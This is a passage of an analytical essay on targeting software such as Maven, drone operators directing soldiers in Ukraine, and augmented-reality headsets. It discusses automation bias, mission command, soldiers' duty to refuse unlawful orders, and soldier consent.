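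The officials said some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

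Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also largely removed a separate check by cutting the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and officials could not say whether one would have raised concerns.

Officials have known roughly what happened for months. In the first week of March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, linked the explosion to an American attack when he spoke to Congress in May. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September, a United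 Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

By September, the full inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, and drafts of the defence bill in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release. By 27 November, the Pentagon still had not published it, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Almost everything known about Maven's part therefore comes from anonymous sources and from a company with a commercial interest in the matter.

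### Data, software or checking

"AI error" can refer to different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. When Volkov's software mistakes the puddle for a vehicle, the failure is in the software, since the camera recorded the puddle correctly and a person can see the mistake on the screen. More training pictures or a higher threshold could reduce such errors.

On the available evidence, the failure at Minab began with a false description in the database, which Maven processed as true. Even a perfect object detector would have missed the school if it had searched an image taken before the school was there. Whether Maven also failed depends on what it was supposed to do. A program that merges 150 sources could compare the date of an image with the date of the attack and warn of a seven-year gap. Palantir says that finding such problems was not its job, and nobody has published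 evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

The checking also failed, partly because people looked too briefly, but also because it required information from outside the system. Someone who spent an hour with the old image and the old database entry would still have seen a military compound. Some of the outside information was easy to get. Commercial satellite images showed the playground, and Stewart and Ali found archived copies of the school's own website.

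This goes beyond automation bias in the psychological sense. Kahn and colleagues distinguish individuals who trust a machine too much from organisations whose procedures lead staff to do so. Analysts who must process a thousand targets for one day, with almost nobody assigned to look for civilians, have little chance to be sceptical. The officers in the Lavender case also alleged a policy, saying the army had allowed them to skip a closer look.

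An army can test whether its checks work. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* proposes limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. But a high approval rate could also mean that the software is very good. Airport security tests its screeners by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images and counting how many they find. A command post could use a similar test to tell the two explanations apart, mixing false targets into its alerts during exercises and counting how many its operators approve.

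Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some. Staff who in February wrongly expected Maven to find outdated entries now have some reason to expect that, and they may check less carefully for the ones it still misses.

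## Directing soldiers from a command post

After an operator decides that an alert is real, he has to describe it to the soldiers it concerns, usually by radio. They then have to locate on the ground what he saw on a screen.

### The path of an order

Suppose two soldiers are walking along a village street, and the operator's drone shows a man crouching behind a shed to one side of them. The operator first has to identify his own soldiers among the small figures on the screen. Then he has to turn the overhead view into directions that make sense at eye level, say them, and wait while a soldier matches them to the street.

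Even "left" and "right" can go wrong, because a drone's picture can have any compass direction at the top. If the camera looks south, a man to the left of the soldiers on the screen is east of them, and for a soldier facing north, east is to the right. The operator can work out the correct direction from two compass bearings:

direction to give = bearing of the threat − heading of the soldier

If the man is due east (90°) and the soldier faces north-east (45°), the man is 45° to the soldier's right, or half right. If the soldier has just turned south (180°) towards a noise, the man is directly to his left (−90°). The soldier's icon on the map doesn't show which way he is facing, and video from 500 metres up may not show it either.

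Errors in position matter more when the threat is close. If the operator relies on the map and the soldier's icon is 5 metres to one side of his true position, the direction to a man 100 metres away is wrong by about 3 degrees. The error grows to about 14 degrees at 20 metres and 27 degrees at 10 metres, which could point the soldier at the wrong door. The operator can avoid this error by working from video that shows both the soldier and the threat.

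Landmarks are easier to follow than angles, provided both people can see them. The operator sees roofs, while a soldier in the street sees walls and gates, so "the house with the grey roof" may mean nothing to him. "The second house" depends on which end of the street he counts from. Armies therefore often number the buildings on a shared picture before a mission. Soldiers who guide a pilot to a target have the reverse problem. They usually use a reliable but slow method, starting with a large feature, such as a road junction, and moving on to smaller ones only after the pilot confirms that he has found it.

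Speaking also adds delay. The 15-word warning "Stop. One man behind the shed, ten metres to your right, moving towards the gate" takes about six seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate, far longer than the delay on a geostationary link. A running man can cover 30 metres in that time, so the directions may be out of date before the speaker finishes. Starting with "Stop" at least lets the soldiers react in the first second.

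The soldier may miss half of the operator's words because of gunfire, think they are meant for someone else, or look behind the wrong shed. The most dangerous mistake is finding the wrong person, such as a resident in the next yard, because the soldier and the operator then both believe they mean the same person. The operator can catch this by asking the soldier to describe the person before acting, which takes several more seconds.

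Short warnings are the most likely to get through. Paton Walsh (2026), in *Dodging the drones*, describes walking along a supply road in eastern Ukraine with three soldiers when a radio warning sent them all running for the trees. They didn't need to know where the drone was to take cover. But an instruction to shoot a particular person works only if the soldier aims at the person identified on the command post's screen.

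### Ukrainian infantry under their own drones

Many Ukrainian infantrymen spend months with little contact beyond their own position except by radio. Rob Lee told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that some brigades keep infantry at the front for at least three months without relief. Many stay six or nine months, and a few have stayed more than a year. They live in a hole in a tree line or in a basement, and drones bring nearly all their food, water and ammunition. Each kilometre of front has only about five or six infantrymen, and the next position may be a kilometre away. According to CBS News' *Ukraine's military evacuates wounded soldier with aerial drone in apparent world-first* (2026), a drone flew out one man who had reportedly been trapped for over a year.

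Ukrainian commanders often tell their infantry not to shoot at Russian soldiers unless they have to, for example when the Russians come within 20 or 30 metres. A small Russian drone often follows the attackers, and if the Ukrainians open fire, its pilot can see where they are. Other drones or artillery can then usually destroy the position. So the infantry report what they see and leave most of the killing to their own drones. The chief surgeon of one Ukrainian corps estimated that only about 2 percent of its casualties came from small arms.

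Holding fire makes sense if drones cause most of the losses, but it leaves the infantry little time when their own drones miss someone, because a man walking covers 25 metres in about 18 seconds. Lee met a soldier from a position that six Russians had entered, where the defenders had to fight them with small arms. A reconnaissance company commander with the call sign Hootor estimates in The Kyiv Independent's *What it takes to survive as a Ukrainian reconnaissance soldier* (2026) that one in ten Russian infiltration attempts succeeds. In bad weather, the infantry may have to fight without drones.

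Remote direction can also help soldiers treat the wounded. When no medic can reach a wounded man, a doctor may talk a soldier beside him through the treatment while a drone drops the supplies. The doctor can't see or touch the wound properly, and the soldier doesn't know enough medicine to treat it alone, but together they may keep the man alive.

Anyone planning a soldier's movements from a screen can easily misjudge the time needed. Paton Walsh's walk should have taken an hour each way, but the round trip took five hours, with at least 14 attacks or close encounters with drones. Each time, the group had to split up, because a lone person is a less tempting target, and then regroup.

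During an attack, the command post becomes more involved. Watling found that a drone from the company's post normally watches the troops move, so that the post can coordinate their movement with jamming, air defence and artillery. The assault troops usually work in sections of seven. The section commander goes with them and decides when each half of the section moves. In a trench, one soldier covers the way ahead, a second throws grenades and a third watches the sky. They can't wait between grenades for an instruction that takes six seconds to say, but the post can still warn them about enemies they can't see. A Ukrainian officer told Kyiv Post that drone crews now commonly talk to infantry during such fights, so that soldiers know where the enemy is without leaving the trench.

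### Russian groups steered by radio

Russian headquarters sometimes direct even a soldier's next few steps. Watling describes groups of two to five men who creep towards Ukrainian positions under thermal sheets or tents, which they hold away from their bodies by handles. Each man has a radio around his neck and a torch between his legs so that he can see his feet, though probably not much else. The command post tracks the group by drone and guides it to its assigned hiding place.

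This allows Russia to use men with little training, and they get through often enough to disrupt Ukrainian supplies and reveal Ukrainian drone crews. But Watling considers the approach inefficient. Russia trains and supports its infantry too little and loses so many men that units don't build up experience. As a result, it often fails to exploit the openings its infantry create.

A command post can guide soldiers this way only while its drone can follow them. *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat* (Axe, 2025) reports that the drones usually belong to a battalion or brigade, whose headquarters relays what it sees by radio. The drones can fly about nine miles (14 kilometres) from their operators, and the luckiest infantry groups now walk farther than that in one operation. In late 2025, a Ukrainian drone operator known as Kriegsforscher reported seeing a Russian assault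 group with its own drone pilot, the first he had seen in four years, but one sighting doesn't show how common this has become.

A drone pilot in the group can compare the video with the ground around him and point to what the others need to see. This avoids many of the errors that arise when someone describes the video over the radio. But he can't watch his surroundings while he watches a screen, and his signal may reveal the group's position.

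Soldiers who depend on a distant guide can die if they lose contact. Low (2026) reports that as many as 15 Russians died in one episode after losing communications. Some Ukrainian drone units have put as many as 15 separate links on a single robot, but an infantryman can't carry that much equipment.

### Drones that push soldiers forward

A drone that guides a soldier also shows his commander whether he has stopped. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front*, Maksym Bakulin, press officer of Ukraine's 14th National Guard Brigade, says Russian commanders use drones both to support their assault troops and to watch them. In an intercepted radio exchange, a soldier says he is wounded and is told, "Don't tell me, go forward!" Bakulin says commanders send such men on because they don't trust what the men say.

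Bakulin speaks for a brigade that is fighting these soldiers, and a line of intercepted radio traffic doesn't show how often this happens. But CEPA also describes intercepts in which Russian commanders micromanage their units with directions, threats and cursing. The pressure Bakulin describes comes from commanders who can see that a man has stopped and order him to keep moving. He doesn't claim that the drones attack men who stop.

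A commander can't tell from video why a soldier isn't moving. A man lying beside a wall may be wounded, hiding from a Ukrainian drone, or refusing to go on. Asking him is the quickest way to find out, but it doesn't help if the commander has already decided not to believe the answer. Bakulin adds that fog and strong wind keep the drones from flying and weaken the attacks.

Russian officers also have reasons to deceive their own superiors. Lee says superiors constantly tell units to take a village by a certain date, and commanders who can't do it sometimes lie or send one man forward to film himself with a flag. The video may be genuine even though Ukraine still holds the village.

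### What close direction can save

The main argument for close direction is that soldiers die because they lack information that someone behind the front has on a screen. Watling's interviews offer some support. Ukrainian officers told him that successful attacks with a careful new method resulted in casualties of about 5 percent of the attackers in favourable terrain and 10 percent in unfavourable terrain, compared with up to 50 percent in unsuccessful assaults without it.

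These figures come from two commanders who developed the method, and they compare successful attacks with failed ones. The method also includes days of reconnaissance, mines on Russian supply routes, and artillery, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from directing soldiers by drone. But the method lets the commander call off the operation at any phase, and he needs a view of the whole attack to know when he should.

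An officer with the call sign Pyrotechnician says in RBC-Ukraine's *'No mission worth senseless loss of lives'* that one of the hardest decisions is to stop an almost complete operation because the risk to the soldiers has become too high. A section commander ten metres from the objective may not know that the group on his flank has failed, but someone watching both groups can tell him to turn back.

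Close direction can also make up for poor training. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) report in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23* that many soldiers had five weeks of training abroad and perhaps a month of exercises as a unit before Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Brigade headquarters ended up managing separate attacks by individual companies. Watling and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Stormbreak* that experienced junior leaders were scarce, so units referred combat decisions to higher headquarters, where the experienced officers were. This was a reasonable response to the shortage, but it overloaded the brigades and limited the size and complexity of their attacks.

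### Smoke, jamming and the commander's view

Commanders who direct soldiers by video need to keep the video feed, even when losing it would protect the soldiers. During the 2023 offensive, Ukrainian troops attacked a Russian company position north of the village of Rivnopil. Artillery laid smoke in front of the Ukrainian tanks, and a group of infantry opened fire from the east. The Russians moved to meet an assault from that side. Another platoon then attacked from the west, and the Russians withdrew, leaving behind five men, whom the Ukrainians captured.

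Smoke had helped to deceive the defenders, yet only 3 percent of Ukrainian artillery missions used it. Watling and Reynolds found that commanders persistently chose to keep their own view of the battlefield rather than hide their soldiers' movements. The low percentage alone doesn't prove this, since an army short of shells may need its guns for other missions. Watling and Reynolds call the choice understandable, because headquarters needed the drones' view to bring down artillery fire quickly. But they think it also reflects how little brigades trusted the officers on the spot to act without direction.

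Watling and colleagues report that commanders often limited the jamming that protected their troops, because it also disrupted their own drones. This gave commanders a better view of the battle and their own soldiers, but it also gave Russian drones and artillery more freedom and made the soldiers easier for the enemy to see.

### Svechin's late order

The usual alternative to close direction is mission command, in which a commander states the aim and leaves the method to those on the spot. It is official US Army doctrine, and the army's manual says that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, Major Wayne Culbreth warns that the army's new software could undermine mission command. A brigade commander has a staff of about 150 to interpret the same map and video that a company commander may be watching on one tablet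 in a shaking basement. Live video can make senior officers feel present and tempt them to act as "general squad leaders". Culbreth wants the software to restrict who can send detailed orders to whom. The system he discusses is still a prototype, so his warning is not evidence that the software has had this effect.

Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, makes a similar argument with a much older example. His August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute draws on the memoirs of Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer and military theorist who took command of a regiment in August 1915. Svechin had worked at Russia's general headquarters, and the exhausted troops he found at the front looked nothing like the army imagined there. McDermott sees the same gap in digital maps, where an icon can show a company's location but not its condition.

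Near Buividy, Svechin received an instruction to stay forward and protect another corps's flank, but his regiment had already been withdrawing for hours. Division headquarters sent him what amounted to a reprimand. When he confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. The staff had written the reprimand largely to protect themselves in their dealings with the other corps.

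McDermott uses Svechin's story as a warning about headquarters that give orders for a situation that no longer exists. But a headquarters with a drone would have seen that the regiment was already on the move, so the story can also support closer observation. McDermott replies that faster communication can't guarantee a suitable order, and that senior officers with a live picture may be more confident that they know enough to give one. The story is also Svechin's own account of a dispute in which he was accused.

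His other example is harder to answer. On the night of 29 August, with communications disrupted and the division in confusion, Svechin's battalion commanders organised a withdrawal so well that he mostly watched. They could do that because they were competent, and McDermott accepts that handing decisions to incompetent subordinates produces disorder. An army like Ukraine's therefore faces a difficult choice, since it can't simply leave undertrained leaders to themselves, but leaders who always wait for instructions get no practice in deciding.

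Ukraine began moving from Soviet methods towards mission command in 2014, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s New Generals Battle the Old System*. In NV's *Intelligence officer highlights major command issues in Ukraine’s military strategy*, an officer with the call sign Pilgrim says that platoon, company and battalion commanders used to make their own decisions, but that the army has since slid back.

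Strict control from above can also make the information headquarters receives less reliable. Nine commanders described the problem for The Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine's fate hangs in the balance* (2025). One, a company commander called Veter, had to send four soldiers to reinforce a position supposedly held by four National Guardsmen. His men found only two, one too badly wounded to walk. The Guardsmen's commander was in radio contact with them but claimed not to have known this. Russian artillery later destroyed the position, and all the soldiers there, including Veter's brother, were declared missing.

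Ruslan Mykula, a co-founder of the mapping project DeepState, told the newspaper that officers hide the loss of positions because they fear being ordered to retake them. Ukraine's General Staff denied that commanders can be punished simply for losing positions and said it encourages openness. If Mykula is right, though, a headquarters that orders an attack after every loss will hear about fewer losses, so its next orders will be worse.

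Jamming limits how much commanders can micromanage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes teams of three to six in which one soldier commands and can call for drones or artillery. A centre farther back watches dozens of feeds but can't control the details through "jamming, lag, and chaos". Nobody seems to have published a comparison of equally trained units under tight and loose control, which would be a fair test of close direction. Without one, the case for close direction is strongest when headquarters call off an attack or pass on what soldiers can't see, and weakest when they dictate each movement.

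### When the two pictures conflict

If an operator and a soldier disagree about what is happening, it helps to ask which of them can see the thing they disagree about, because rank doesn't show who is right.

In the doorway example, the soldiers are 40 metres from the house. The operator, watching the drone's video, might say the figure has a rifle while the nearer soldier thinks it is a spade. They should go by what the soldier sees, because the soldier can make out details of about 1 centimetre, while each pixel in the drone's video covers about 6 centimetres. But if the operator is using the ground robot's zoomed-in camera, each pixel covers less than half a centimetre, and he may see the hands better than the soldier does.

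The operator should therefore say which camera he is using and describe what it shows, for example "something long across his chest". The soldier can compare that description with what he sees, but if he hears only "rifle", he can only decide whether to believe it.

Suppose the drone now shows a second person moving along the back wall towards the corner of the house. The soldiers can't see behind the house, so they shouldn't doubt the operator just because everything looks quiet to them. They should take cover before asking questions. But if the operator says the house is empty and a soldier hears voices inside, the team should believe the soldier, because the drone can't see through the roof.

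When the operator and a soldier disagree about whether to shoot, the one who objects to shooting should normally prevail, because a shot cannot be undone. If the operator sees a child behind the target, he should be able to stop the soldiers from firing. If a soldier sees raised hands, he should hold his fire even if the operator is sure of a threat. Waiting can be dangerous too, but a soldier who waits can still shoot a moment later.

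This rule needs an exception for soldiers under immediate attack. The Kyiv Independent reports that in the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drones had zeroed in on a house in an abandoned village when a Russian soldier walked out, claiming to surrender. He pulled out a grenade, and seconds later a Ukrainian reconnaissance team on the ground shot him dead. The account comes from a team member, call sign Psycho, who said there was "no time to think". A hand grenade is about 6 centimetres across, or one pixel in the drone's picture of the doorway, so an operator would probably not have recognised it. A soldier who had to ask permission to fire could have been killed while waiting.

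The commander may know something that neither the operator nor the soldiers can see, for example that another Ukrainian team is approaching the house from the far side. He therefore needs to be able to forbid an attack even when they agree on it. But in the example he is busy with another screen, and the soldiers will reach the door in half a minute. They can give him more time by stopping behind a wall. Before the operator tells them to wait there, he should check that the wall also hides them from the yard and that no Russian drone is overhead.

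## Soldiers whose senses and judgement are augmented

A soldier at the scene can catch an operator's mistake because he sees what is happening directly. Headsets now in trials could weaken that check by displaying the conclusions of headquarters or software in his field of view. These headsets are the most visible equipment of the augmented soldier, whose senses, strength, alertness or judgement are extended by wearable, implanted or chemical aids.

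### From IVAS to Soldier Borne Mission Command

The US Army's first such headset was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft developed from its HoloLens goggles. Its see-through display could lay thermal and low-light images, a compass and map data over the soldier's view. It could also show the picture from his rifle's sight, so he could aim without raising the rifle to his eye.

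An infantry company tested the IVAS 1.0 headset at Fort Bragg in June 2022. According to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), the company did better on its missions with its usual equipment than with the headset. On a live-fire range for pairs, soldiers with IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most of the soldiers reported at least one symptom, such as dizziness, headache, nausea or tunnel vision. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours. Soldiers also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe.

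The Army stopped testing and producing IVAS headsets in April 2025. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the GAO, the American government's spending watchdog, puts the cost at about $1.8 billion and says that nearly 10,000 headsets will go into storage. The Army also made more than 400 of a later version, IVAS 1.2. A spokesperson says in Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* that this version worked well enough in low light but cost too much to produce in quantity. But the GAO found that IVAS 1.2 did not adequately fix the earlier problems with low light and weight, according to Seck's *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*. Some soldiers have worn IVAS 1.2 on patrol at the Mexican border.

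Three companies are making prototypes for the replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril, which took over IVAS from Microsoft, worked with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley on glasses that weigh about 110 grams. A bar with night-vision and thermal sensors folds down over them after dark. According to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), Army Rangers tried the glasses near Seattle in August, and Anduril executive Quay Barnett then said the bar was not the right solution for night use. In the next version, cameras will feed 4K displays close to the eyes, giving a view about 70 percent wider than current night-vision systems. Software will be able to draw the same symbols on the display at night as during the day.

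Anduril makes larger claims for its EagleEye headsets. NextGenDefense describes a display that shows teammates in their positions inside a building instead of as dots on a flat map, and software that reveals threats behind obstacles. Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye's Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging* adds that the glasses receive live information from Lattice, Anduril's network of sensors and weapons. These claims come from Anduril, and no independent test results are public.

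The other two companies are Rivet and the American branch of Elbit Systems. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet has delivered 70 pairs of "smart glasses". Rivet's chief executive hopes soldiers will use them to speak to AI agents that direct drones, but The Vanguard USA's *Rivet pitches smart glasses for soldiers to direct AI agents* notes that the Army has announced no such requirement. Elbit's $120.5 million contract dates from March 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract to Establish a New Class* (2026).

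None of these headsets is in general use. Anduril is due to deliver 170 of its redesigned prototypes, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. Barnett expects that the Army could choose a winner and order production in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

### What a highlighted target does to attention

A mark in the display helps a soldier find whatever it points to, but it can make him miss something else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) studied this problem for the US Army in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. People searched a simulated landscape for hidden targets, identified each one and gave its direction, while also monitoring information on a display. Cues pointed to some of the targets.

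The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to overlook an unexpected target in the same scene, even a more important one, such as a nuclear device. This effect was smaller when the symbols stayed fixed to points in the landscape rather than to the screen. It was smaller still when the display was handheld instead of in front of the eyes, but handheld cues also gave less help in finding the expected targets.

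In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested the related danger of wrong cues. Fifty-six people searched a room containing 48 objects for one they had just been shown. Some had no help, while others had an arrow, a small map or a picture of the object in an augmented-reality headset. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. The arrow and the map, which gave a location, helped more than the picture did. But when the cues were wrong, people were most likely to follow the most effective kind without examining the object properly. This is automation bias, and the wearer of a headset can't easily look away from the display.

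That experiment did not test whether cues hide other targets. Newer work with a desktop screen, a headset and virtual reality included a rarer, more important target without a cue. The cues clearly sped up the search, but there was only a trend towards people missing the important target. Recent evidence is therefore stronger for the danger of wrong cues than of correct ones. Both dangers may be greater in combat, where a soldier has less time to look at the rest of the scene and more reason to watch the outlined figure.

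### Two opinions from one source

Suppose an operator wrongly takes one civilian in ten for an enemy, and so does a soldier. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one civilian in a hundred. Now suppose the operator's judgement appears as a red outline in the soldier's display, and the soldier accepts some of these outlines without checking. The share of civilians whom both take for enemies becomes

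e₁ × (r + (1 − r) × e₂)

where e₁ is the operator's error rate, e₂ is the soldier's own error rate, and r is the share of outlines that the soldier accepts unchecked.

| Outlines accepted unchecked | Civilians whom both take for enemies |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| All | 10.0% |

If the soldier accepts half of the outlines, the operator would have to cut his own error rate from 10 percent to about 1.8 percent for the pair to do as well as before. These error rates are invented, and real mistakes are rarely unrelated. A radio message can also influence a soldier, but a red outline usually gives him no description to compare with what he sees. The outline also stays in view, whereas he may forget or mishear a spoken warning.

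The problem is worse if the outline comes from software that both people use. The operator sees a box labelled "hostile" and asks the soldier to confirm it. The soldier sees the same box, drawn by the same program from the same drone picture, and says yes. Each believes he has a second opinion, and the log will contain two confirmations, although the software made only one detection.

In the doorway example, the nearer soldier may see that the long object is a spade if he looks at the figure before a red outline appears around it. If the outline is already there, he may look only long enough to aim. If the software marked the figure while it was still inside the house, the soldier could not check the mark when it appeared. He may have been treating the figure as an enemy for half a minute by the time it steps out.

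Designers could keep most of the benefit of a cue by having it show the soldier where to look but not what is there. The headset could also hide a label until he has reported what he sees, though he won't always have time for that. A label should at least show who or what produced it, and when. Anduril's controller has a button that clears the display and restores the soldier's natural view, but he won't think to press it unless he already suspects a problem.

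### The case for better-equipped soldiers

Many wrongful shootings begin with a soldier who can't see properly. He may be tired, it may be dark, and the person in front of him may be holding something. Better sensors could help him see while leaving the judgement to him. If a 4K display spread 3,840 pixels across 84 degrees, the width that Anduril's founder has claimed for EagleEye, each pixel would cover about 1.5 centimetres at 40 metres. That is close to what good eyesight can do in daylight, and it might let a soldier recognise a spade at night. The sensors would have to be as sharp as the display, and nobody outside the programme has shown that they are.

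Knowing the positions of friendly troops also prevents deaths. If the headset shows two of them behind a wall, a soldier has a reason not to fire through it. Marking friends is safer than marking enemies, because a mistaken friendly mark usually makes a soldier hesitate, although hesitating in front of an enemy can get him killed. The risk is that soldiers will assume anyone without a friendly mark is an enemy, when that person may be a resident or a friendly soldier whose battery is flat.

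Software could also mark schools, clinics and raised hands. Live video from the drone would strengthen the second check by letting a soldier verify the operator's claim himself. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a study from a US Army laboratory and its partners, argues that target highlighting can improve soldiers' performance.

These arguments are reasonable, but they support extending a soldier's senses more than making judgements for him. In the example above, a headset without labels that halved the soldier's own error rate would reduce shared mistakes from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the headset also led him to accept half of the red outlines unchecked, shared mistakes would rise to about 5.3 percent. In the only detailed public test of a military headset so far, soldiers shot worse and complained of difficulty telling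 friend from foe. Newer headsets may do better, but soldiers need to test them on people they should not shoot as well as on targets they should hit.

### The duty to refuse

Soldiers also have legal reasons to judge the orders they receive. The Red Cross's study of customary international law lists a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, obeying an order excuses a soldier from responsibility for a war crime only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. In American military law, obeying an order is a defence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

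The standard case on obeying illegal orders is My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in 1968. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders. An American military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973, because anyone would have known that it was illegal to kill unresisting people under guard. To recognise this, however, the soldiers had to see the people, understand that they were helpless, and know that the order was to kill them.

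Whether an order is lawful depends, in many cases, on facts that its words don't contain. "Shoot the prisoners" is always unlawful. "Engage the marked man in the doorway" sounds lawful, and giving it is a crime only if whoever gives it knows that the man is a civilian or is surrendering. To refuse it, the soldier has to notice that the man's hands are empty or that he is showing a white cloth, realise that he is the man the order refers to, understand that no threat justifies shooting him, and be physically able not to fire.

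A false mark can interfere with each mental step. It may cover the hands, draw the soldier's eyes away from the cloth, or persuade him that headquarters knows something he doesn't. International law requires a soldier in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, but the mark can remove his doubt without giving him any new evidence. If he then shoots, a court may find that he made an honest and reasonable mistake. That would be fair to him, but the duty to refuse would not have protected anyone. Investigators would have to ask who made the mark, what they knew and whether they had checked it.

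### Stimulation, stimulants and brain interfaces

Some aids act on soldiers' brains rather than on what they see. Researchers have demonstrated much smaller effects than armies and companies say they are aiming for.

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp. In 2014, Lindsey McIntire and colleagues at the US Air Force's research laboratory kept 30 people awake for 30 hours. Ten received stimulation, ten had caffeine gum and ten had neither. Those who received stimulation stayed more vigilant than the others and felt less tired. But the groups were very small, and when Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people in 2015, they found no reliable effect on thinking.

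Stimulants have a clearer effect. Caffeine, dextroamphetamine and modafinil all help tired people stay awake and respond, and the US Air Force has allowed pilots to use such drugs on long missions. But in a Canadian experiment published by Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau in 1997, people who took modafinil during 64 hours without sleep became overconfident about their answers. An overconfident soldier is a worse check on an operator because he is less likely to look again.

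Extreme tiredness is dangerous too. In 2001, the Norwegian psychologist Rolf Larsen reported on exhausted officer cadets who were ordered to fire on what they expected to be dummies. The targets were living people, and the instructors had secretly made the weapons harmless. More than half of the cadets pulled the trigger. A drug that kept them alert enough to notice might have improved their restraint, but several hours of sleep would be safer.

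Brain–computer interfaces turn signals from the brain into commands. People with paralysis have used implants to move cursors and robotic arms. Healthy soldiers have so far used simpler equipment. In an Australian demonstration in 2023, a soldier with sensors on his head steered a robot dog by looking at flickering squares in a headset. The system detected which square his brain was responding to, with up to 94 percent accuracy, but could not read his intentions. An error rate of 6 percent is tolerable for steering a robot but too high for deciding whether to shoot. Armies want faster links that need no surgery, although no army has shown one that works in combat.

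### The passengers in "ZeroS"

In *ZeroS*, Watts (2017) imagines soldiers who can't check anything. Kodjo Asante, a fish farmer, dies in a raid off West Africa, and a military team restarts his brain and recruits him. Surgeons install a switch that separates his conscious mind from his body, which fights faster without conscious control. Asante stays awake as a "passenger" who can hear and feel but sees only a blur, because his eyes now move too quickly for conscious sight. During one exercise, his view clears for an instant as his body aims at a robot, and the body fires before he can do anything. Another implant ensures that the body complies with orders.

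Later in the story, soldiers of his unit shoot children. Their superiors hold the logs and still don't know why it happened.

Asante would do very well in a test of speed and accuracy, but he lacks what he would need to refuse an order. He can't see whom he is about to shoot, has no time to understand what is happening, and can't stop his own hand. His superiors can't make up for this by collecting more data. A log can show where each soldier stood and when he fired, but it includes a reason only if someone records one. After an ordinary shooting, investigators can ask the soldier why he fired, though he may lie or misremember. Asante couldn't tell them why even if he answered honestly, because he did not make the decision.

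No real equipment can separate a soldier from his body in this way, but logs from a real headset would have a milder form of the same limit. They could record that a soldier's eyes rested on a white cloth for half a second, yet he may have failed to notice it, as the radiologists failed to notice the gorilla.

### Consent and body data

Watts also shows that an agreement can be formally correct and still mean little. The recruiter insists that Asante state clearly what he is agreeing to, but Asante "signs" by looking at letters on a screen, with enemies minutes away, and he will stay dead if he refuses.

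Real soldiers have more choice than that, but less than ordinary patients. American pilots who took dextroamphetamine signed a form stating that taking it was voluntary, but that a commander could still declare a pilot who refused it unfit for the mission. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American military gave troops a drug against nerve gas without asking for their informed consent, although regulators had not yet approved that use. Congress later allowed only the president to waive consent for such drugs.

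A soldier can stop using some aids more easily than others. He can take off a headset, and a stimulant wears off within a day or so, but removing an implant takes surgery. An implant also needs support after he leaves the army. In 2020, the American company Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving some blind patients with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair. A soldier would need a promise of lifelong care before he could sensibly agree to an implant.

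Headsets and body sensors can also record where their wearers look, what they say, where they are and how fast their hearts beat. An enemy can use such data. In 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs there. A soldier's own army can also misuse the data. A commander who takes a racing pulse as a sign of cowardice could withhold a promotion, and soldiers who expect this will loosen their sensors to prevent accurate readings.

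Deleting all recordings after each mission would protect soldiers' privacy, but it would also destroy evidence. After a wrongful shooting, the recording might show that a false red outline appeared a second before the soldier fired. That could clear him and lead investigators to whoever drew the outline. An army could keep the detailed recordings from a soldier's daily superiors, open them only for medical care or an investigation, and let his lawyer see whatever the investigators see.

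## Robots that attack and take prisoners

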